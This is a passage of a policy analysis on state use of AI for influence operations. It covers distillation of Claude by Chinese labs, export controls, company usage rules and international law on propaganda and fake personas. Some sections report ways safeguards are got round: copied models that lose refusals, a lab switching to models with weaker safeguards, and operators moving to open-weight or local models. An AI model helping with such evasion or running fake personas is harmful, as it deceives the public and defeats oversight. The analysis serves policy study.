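Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak it reached nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months and 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

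Anthropic warns that its safeguards don't carry over to the copies. A copied model may learn to write and plan more like Claude without learning to refuse the same requests. Several of these labs publish open-weight models, so a propagandist could get some of the improvement for free. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from tighter controls on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing rejects similar claims in a US intelligence advisory. The labs mainly wanted to copy coding, reasoning and the ability to act as agents, so it isn't clear how much persuasive skill the copies gained.

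Some American officials have suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the copying, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Lawfare reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". It also reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. A ban could keep Chinese models out of American companies' products, but it wouldn't delete copies in Russia or Iran.

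The US could instead restrict new open-weight releases by American companies. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow way to do this. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help if they apply at the right points, but accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Developers have already published the weights of models that can write propaganda text.

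### What controls could still affect

Controls have a better chance of slowing AI agents. An agent that manages hundreds of accounts has to get a long series of steps right, so small differences in reliability add up. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, the chance is 90 percent. A few mistakes may not matter to someone running spam accounts, but they could expose a carefully built persona.

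Iran and China reportedly built agents on downloadable Chinese models, and those agents ran crude campaigns, which suggests a better model might have helped. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the best open-weight models only about 15 percent behind closed ones in performance in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and thought the gap might keep closing. Keeping the best closed models from a hostile state may therefore delay its development of better agents but not prevent it.

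Limits on chips and refusals by companies should matter more for video than for text, because video takes far more computing power. Operators already have to combine tools. Claude couldn't generate images, for example, so the man in Bangladesh who had it write 1,500 image prompts probably took them to another company's model. If every company that sold a good video generator refused to imitate real politicians, it would inconvenience groups like Storm-1516, but they could still use open-weight video models or hire actors as they did before.

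Controls can also make it harder to work at scale. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. They sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and talked to at least 25,000 people. This was fraud, but a state could use the same method to hold long political conversations, which persuade better than posts. The studio relied on Chinese resellers for a stream of new accounts, and Anthropic can now demand proof of identity from accounts that look suspicious.

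Identity checks hinder someone who needs thousands of accounts more than someone who needs one. Anthropic traced LKM's network of fake news sites to a single Claude account, held by an agency in France, where Claude is freely available. A hostile state could avoid any ban on its own country by hiring such a firm.

Strict safeguards can also send people to a less careful company. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling its results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Propagandists could do the same, so safeguards are only about as effective as those of the least strict company with a good enough model.

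Pushing operators off commercial models also makes them harder to monitor, because a company can't read what someone types into a model on a private server. The Next Web describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. When an operation reaches few people, it may be more useful for the company to watch the account for a few weeks before closing it.

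### Whom the companies' own rules restrain

AI companies also set rules for their customers. The rules below date from 2024 and 2025, except for Anthropic's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which it cited in its 2026 report. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the industry's term for networks of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them.

| Company | What it bans | What it has published about government use |
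|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour and disinformation | Exceptions for selected agencies, which left the ban on disinformation campaigns in place |
| OpenAI | Deceit, impersonation and election interference | National security work needs the company's approval |
| Google | Impersonation meant to deceive, and misleading claims about democratic processes | Exceptions possible where the public benefit outweighs the harm |
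| Meta (Llama models) | Creating or promoting disinformation | US defence agencies may use Llama despite a general ban on military use |

These bans cover fake personas and invented stories better than they cover slanted news. Entorno Diario, the Pentagon-linked outlet that arranged accurate facts misleadingly, might have complied with most of them. Meta also can't see what people do with Llama on their own servers. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what the model is used for.

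Companies do sometimes enforce these rules against governments friendly to the US. Anthropic banned the account behind the influence operation it linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. It also banned an account it tied to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, which had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. But both customers used the ordinary service, whereas a government can negotiate its own contract.

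Anthropic gave the clearest published answer on such contracts in June 2024. The exceptions to its usage policy let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, including to identify covert influence campaigns, but not to run disinformation campaigns. Later contracts may differ, and companies rarely publish them in full.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 raised the same problem indirectly. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful use", while Anthropic wanted guarantees that it would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the dispute, says that existing laws on both have wide loopholes. It also finds little sign that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon added meaningful restrictions beyond those laws.

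The public argument was about surveillance and weapons, but the same contract wording would also matter for influence operations. Clandestine influence operations abroad can be lawful for the US military, so a contract that allows every lawful use could let the military use the model to write as fake foreign personas, even though the company bans ordinary customers from doing so. The model might still refuse some requests because of its training, unless the company supplied a version that refused less.

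Even if a company held firm, the Pentagon could buy from a competitor or run an open-weight model on its own servers, as the GRU's contractor did in its apartment. If a democracy wants to stop its own armed forces from using AI to run fake personas, it will have to outlaw the practice.

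## Could states agree on rules for influence operations?

A national law would bind only the country that passed it. Its rivals and allies could go on running fake personas. International rules might restrain them, but the existing ones cover little propaganda. The governments most eager for new rules also want to restrict speech that is true and openly attributed.

### Influence without coercion

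The main existing rule is non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other may decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed, trained and paid the Contra rebels, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The judges called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention and found that this support was coercive. But they found that America's economic pressure, which included ending aid, cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposing a trade embargo, did not break the rule.

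If an embargo isn't coercive enough, a video rarely will be. The forged film of the frigate meets only half the test, because it concerns a decision that belongs to the port's government but leaves that government free to choose, even if officials who believe it will choose for a bad reason. A false message that the polling stations have closed comes closer to coercion, because it stops people from voting rather than persuading them. Some lawyers would count any deception that takes away a real choice as coercion, but most states haven't adopted that view.

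The court also considered *Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare*, a CIA manual for the Contras. It held the US responsible for encouraging breaches of the laws of war because the manual recommended violence against civilians such as local judges, not because of its advice on propaganda.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026) concludes that the rule of non-intervention, as states now understand it, may not cover many common forms of foreign manipulation. Other rules fill small parts of the gap. A 1966 human rights treaty requires states to prohibit propaganda for war and incitement to hatred, although the US joined with a reservation protecting free speech. States must also take reasonable steps to prevent activities on their territory from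 seriously harming other countries. That duty might cover a troll farm, but states developed it mainly for problems such as pollution.

A few governments read the existing law more broadly. In December 2020 New Zealand, one of America's closest partners, said in its official position that a long, coordinated disinformation campaign could be unlawful intervention if, for example, it significantly undermined a country's pandemic response. American military accounts were spreading fear of Chinese vaccines at about the same time. That operation looked a lot like New Zealand's example, but meeting New Zealand's test would require proof of significant damage to public health, which nobody has measured.

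A group of international lawyers took a similar approach in 2021 in the Oxford Process's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, which covers false claims about Covid vaccines and attempts to manipulate voters. The signatories argued that states already have a duty to avoid information operations that intervene in other countries, incite violence or violate human rights, and that a state fighting such operations must itself respect freedom of expression. The statement is useful to a government that wants to object to an operation, but it binds no state because its signatories were scholars and practitioners.

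### Earlier attempts to regulate propaganda

States have tried to regulate propaganda directly. In 1936, members of the League of Nations agreed on a convention on radio broadcasting. It required governments to stop broadcasts of incorrect statements likely to harm international understanding if the broadcaster knew, or should have known, that the statements were incorrect. It also banned broadcasts that incited war or encouraged people in another country to threaten that country's internal order or security. Germany, Italy and Japan, whose broadcasts worried the others most, never joined.

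Democracies had helped write the convention to counter fascist radio, but its ban on threatening internal order applied even to true broadcasts. That made it attractive to governments that feared accurate foreign news and jammed Western stations. In the 1980s the Soviet Union and several of its allies joined, while Britain, France, Australia and the Netherlands withdrew.

Two UN General Assembly declarations show how far states could agree during the Cold War. The 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations passed without a vote. It condemned armed intervention and "all other forms of interference" against a state's political, economic and cultural elements, and told states to refrain from propaganda for wars of aggression. Both sides could accept it because it didn't define those other forms of interference.

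A second declaration, in 1981, was more specific, and states no longer agreed. It said states must abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in another country's affairs. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 120 votes to 22, with most Western democracies against. The wording covers hostile statements even if they are true and openly attributed, so a government could have cited it against an accurate broadcast about its political prisoners.

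### "Information security"

Russian and Chinese proposals since then have had the same problem. Western governments usually talk about cybersecurity, meaning protecting computers and networks. The Russian and Chinese governments prefer "information security", which also includes protecting a society from harmful ideas. In 2009, members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which those two countries lead, signed an agreement whose list of threats includes information that harms another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment".

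In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct to the UN. Signatories would help curb information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability. Russia also published a draft convention that year, which listed as threats both disinformation and material that eroded a society's traditional values. A revised code from six governments in 2015 dropped the promise to curb destabilising information, but states would still pledge not to use information technology to undermine each other's stability.

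An exiled Russian journalist might report, accurately and under her own name, how many soldiers have died in Ukraine. If an American broadcaster published her work, the Kremlin could say, perhaps correctly, that it undermines Russia's stability. "Undermining stability" could also describe France's signed replies to false claims, or a tool that helps people in Beijing read foreign news.

Democracies have objected that such rules would give international approval to censorship. Human rights law protects people's freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers", and a treaty that judged information by whether it threatened stability would work against that freedom. Democratic governments have also generally argued that existing law applies online, and that states should follow it before negotiating new rules. This argument is weaker for propaganda than for hacking, because existing law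 covers little propaganda.

The Russian and Chinese governments have real grievances. The CIA secretly funded broadcasts into the Soviet bloc, and the American military ran fake accounts aimed at Russia's and China's neighbours. But the codes they propose would restrict much more than covert operations like these. A rule against fake personas would have covered the American accounts without restricting journalists.

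### The UN forum in late 2026

UN talks on information technology and security began in 1998 with a Russian proposal, and propaganda has never been their main subject. A working group finished five years of negotiations in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that Nigeria warned on behalf of the African Group that deepfakes and manipulated content were damaging political transitions and postwar recovery. The EU and the US raised concerns about threats to elections. But the compromises Digital Watch describes cover other issues, including ransomware, spyware and critical infrastructure.

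International law was arguably the most divisive subject, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation. Many states wanted to work out how existing law applied, while Russia, Iran and their allies wanted a new treaty.

The dispute continued in the group's successor, a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. At its first session in March 2026, Russia began by challenging how the chair had been nominated. States couldn't agree on the agenda for July or on who would lead the working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Most states that spoke wanted to put existing rules into practice, and only China stressed that developing them further was equally important.

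At the July meeting Russia again pressed for binding agreements. NAIIS, a Russian expert association, took part in the preparatory talks. Its *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) calls progress towards binding obligations the Mechanism's most important function. NAIIS wants those obligations to draw on Russia's proposed convention. The working groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

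The forum works by consensus, so Russia can block a narrow rule against fake personas and democracies can block a broad one against destabilising information. Countries in neither camp may matter more. Russian and French operators have pretended to be citizens of African countries, which gives those countries' governments a good reason to want the narrow rule. But some of these governments also censor their critics and might prefer the broad one.

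### The Council of Europe's narrower approach

The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, so its members can negotiate without a Russian veto. On 15 May 2026, their ministers asked the secretary general for proposals on a legal instrument, possibly a framework convention, which would set binding principles but leave much of the detail to states (Council of Europe, *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*, 2026). Secretary General Alain Berset has since told the Council's parliamentary assembly that work towards such a convention is a significant step, but there is no agreed text.

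The feasibility study distinguishes legitimate influence from interference differently from the Russian and Chinese codes. It treats open and lawful diplomacy, lobbying and public communication as legitimate, and uses "interference" for conduct that is manipulative, deceptive, coercive or covert. It also recognises that operators can manipulate people with true information by hiding its source or having many accounts repeat it.

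The experts disagreed about whether to make such conduct a crime. Supporters noted that national laws already punish some relevant acts, such as bribery, hacking and illegal campaign funding. They thought countries could extradite suspects and help each other's investigations more easily if a convention recognised these acts as part of foreign manipulation. Opponents feared for free speech and thought new provisions could cause legal uncertainty by duplicating existing treaties. The experts left the question to whoever drafts the instrument, and agreed only that criminal law should be a last resort.

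The opponents have reason to fear for free speech. Officials from Georgia and Azerbaijan attended the experts' meetings. In 2024 Georgia's parliament passed a law requiring media outlets and charities that get more than a fifth of their money from abroad to register as serving a foreign power's interests. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Resolution 2593* (2025) warned against using transparency rules as a pretext for restricting civil society. Governments can label their critics foreign agents without a Russian treaty, so even a narrow convention would have to protect people who receive foreign money openly.

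The study lists seven elements for a possible instrument, including media literacy, election security and guidance on naming those responsible, but none of them would directly limit what members' governments do abroad either. A convention built on that list would help France counter Russian fake accounts at home, but it would not stop France from running fake accounts that pose as Malians.

### Four possible rules, three cases

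A useful rule would cover deceptive operations but not honest ones. Three cases can test a proposed rule. In the first, a state runs a network of fake locals, such as the invented harbour pilot and his forty neighbours. In the second, a defence ministry funds a news site that publishes accurate but slanted articles, and names itself only on the "about" page. In the third, an embassy posts an obviously AI-generated cartoon mocking a foreign leader under its own name.

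| Rule | Fake locals | Slanted news site | Signed cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban false content | Caught only when they post falsehoods | Mostly allowed | Allowed, unless someone takes it literally |
| Ban hidden sponsors and fake people | Caught | Depends on how visible the sponsor must be | Allowed |
| Protect elections and health emergencies | Caught only on those subjects | Depends on whether the rule covers true content | A cartoon about a candidate might be caught |
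| Require labels on AI-generated state messages | Caught only if AI made the posts | Readers learn about the AI but perhaps not the sponsor | Allowed with a label |

**Banning false content** would miss much of the deception. The harbour pilot could share the frigate's real track without breaking the rule. A site like Entorno Diario, which arranged almost entirely accurate facts to mislead, could also comply. Someone would also have to decide what is true. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison, and it has used that law against people who described what its soldiers did in Ukraine. A treaty could limit the ban to states' own messages and to statements they know are false, as the 1936 convention partly did, but governments would still argue about which false statements were deliberate.

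**Banning hidden sponsors and fake people** fits the three cases best. It would prohibit the fake locals whether or not their posts are true, and it would allow the embassy's cartoon. Whether it would prohibit the news site depends on how the rule defines a hidden sponsor. An "about" page would be enough if the rule only required disclosure somewhere. If the rule required the sponsor's name on every article, advert and social media profile, the site would have to add it or break the rule.

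This rule would have outlawed LC-Cassock, the CIA's disguised magazines in East Germany, which some people would defend. It could also endanger journalists in Russia or Iran if it required them to use their real names. The rule should therefore require the government to disclose its own role but let individual writers keep their pseudonyms. It should also distinguish an outlet that a government directs from one that takes a grant and makes its own editorial decisions. Otherwise hostile governments could treat every grant as proof of an influence operation.

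**Protecting certain targets** could attract the widest support, because every government will eventually need its citizens to trust a vaccine. But a rule against all foreign influence on elections would go much too far. In April 2016, before the referendum on EU membership, President Obama said in London that Britain would be at the "back of the queue" for an American trade deal. He was openly trying to influence the vote, and British voters could judge his statement with that in mind. The rule makes more sense if it bans only deception about elections and health emergencies. Even then, it would cover the campaign against Chinese vaccines but probably not the frigate video, which concerned a decision on docking rights. The rival might also claim that its video was a health warning.

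**Requiring labels on AI-generated messages** would be a small burden for honest governments, since a label would hardly spoil an obvious joke. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for deepfakes and lets obvious satire use an unobtrusive label, but it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which an international rule would have to cover. A labelling rule would also miss fake locals whose posts are written by people, as the Internet Research Agency's were. Readers of a site like La Tilde might learn that the pictures were AI-generated without noticing which government had paid for them.

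States could combine these rules by banning fake people and hidden government sponsors generally, and treating deception about elections and health emergencies as the most serious breach. They could also require AI labels, but these can't replace the sponsor's name.

### Who would catch a breach?

The rule that fits the cases best is also hard to enforce, because it covers something that operators hide. Social media companies can see login details and payments, and AI companies can see what operators type. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, and they have their own interests. A body that simply accepted their word would struggle to convince the accused state, but companies may be reluctant to share users' data with other governments. Independent researchers and agencies such as France's VIGINUM can publish technical evidence, though they often can't tell which official gave the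 order.

Breaches of a labelling rule would be even harder to prove for text. Detectors sometimes flag human writing, and a state could deny that it had used AI. A false factual claim is often easier to check, since the port can test its water, but proving that the speaker knew the claim was false also requires inside evidence.

The law on contractors makes this worse. In the Nicaragua case, the judges did not hold the US responsible for abuses by the Contras, even though it had financed and armed them, because nobody had proved that it controlled the operations in question. By similar reasoning, a government is responsible if it tells a firm to create fake local personas, but it might not be if it pays a sympathetic firm and asks no questions. A new rule could close that gap by also covering states that knowingly pay for such work.

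Proving a breach might not change much. An injured state can protest, expel diplomats or impose sanctions. The law also allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender stop. Because these must be proportionate and aimed at the responsible state, a new rule should explicitly exclude deceiving that state's public. Otherwise, states could use any accusation as an excuse to run similar operations themselves.

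Courts may not help either. The US withdrew from the Nicaragua case before the judgment and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

A 1953 UN convention on the right of correction offers a gentler precedent. If a false news report harms a country's foreign relations, its government can send a correction to the state where the report appeared, which must pass it to the media there. If that state refuses, the UN secretary-general publicises the correction. Few countries have joined, and censors could ignore it. But a similar right of reply for the targets of fake personas would add information without removing any or punishing anyone for speaking.

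### Can one country start a norm?

A democracy could also begin alone by promising never to use fake people or hidden sponsors to influence a foreign public. That promise wouldn't create international law on its own. Customary law forms when many states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and a government that avoids deception only because it thinks deception is unwise hasn't shown that belief. It would need to say that such deception is unlawful, or should be, and persuade other states to do the same.

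Unilateral pledges have sometimes spread to other countries. In April 2022 the US pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites. More than thirty countries made the same pledge, and that December 155 states voted for a UN resolution supporting it, though Russia and China voted against. Such a test is easy to detect because it scatters debris that other countries can track. Fake personas leave no such physical evidence, so other governments would find it much harder to check whether a state was keeping a pledge about them.

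Biological weapons are the more worrying precedent. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972, with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The American pledge helped to create a norm that most countries have respected, but it didn't restrain America's main rival. A pledge on fake personas would probably also influence allies and undecided countries long before it influenced Russia.

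A pledge would also need to cover every part of the government, including the armed forces and intelligence agencies, as well as contractors. The White House's 2014 promise on vaccination programmes bound only the CIA, so it didn't stop the military's campaign against Chinese vaccines. The pledge would need the force of law so that a secret order couldn't override it.

Compliance would be easier to check if each government kept a public register of every site and account it runs or pays for to influence foreign audiences. If researchers traced an unlisted site to a government contractor, they would have found a breach without having to argue about whether an "about" page was clear enough. The register would miss operations that nobody could trace. It would also give censors a list of sites to block, although they can already find and block most openly signed ones.

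A government that makes such a pledge has more to lose if someone exposes one of its covert operations. Critics could accuse it of breaking its word as well as lying, and rivals could quote the pledge in later negotiations. Diplomats might reasonably prefer no promise to one that their own military will break. But a government that condemns foreign operations already faces the charge of hypocrisy when someone exposes its own, even without a formal pledge.

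A state's response to being caught can matter as much as the breach. The judges in the Nicaragua case reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but claims an exception tends to confirm the rule, because it accepts that the rule exists. If a government caught running fake personas calls them unlawful, shuts them down and tells the people it deceived, the norm may survive. The Pentagon did much less after the vaccine campaign, privately admitting "missteps" to the Philippine government.
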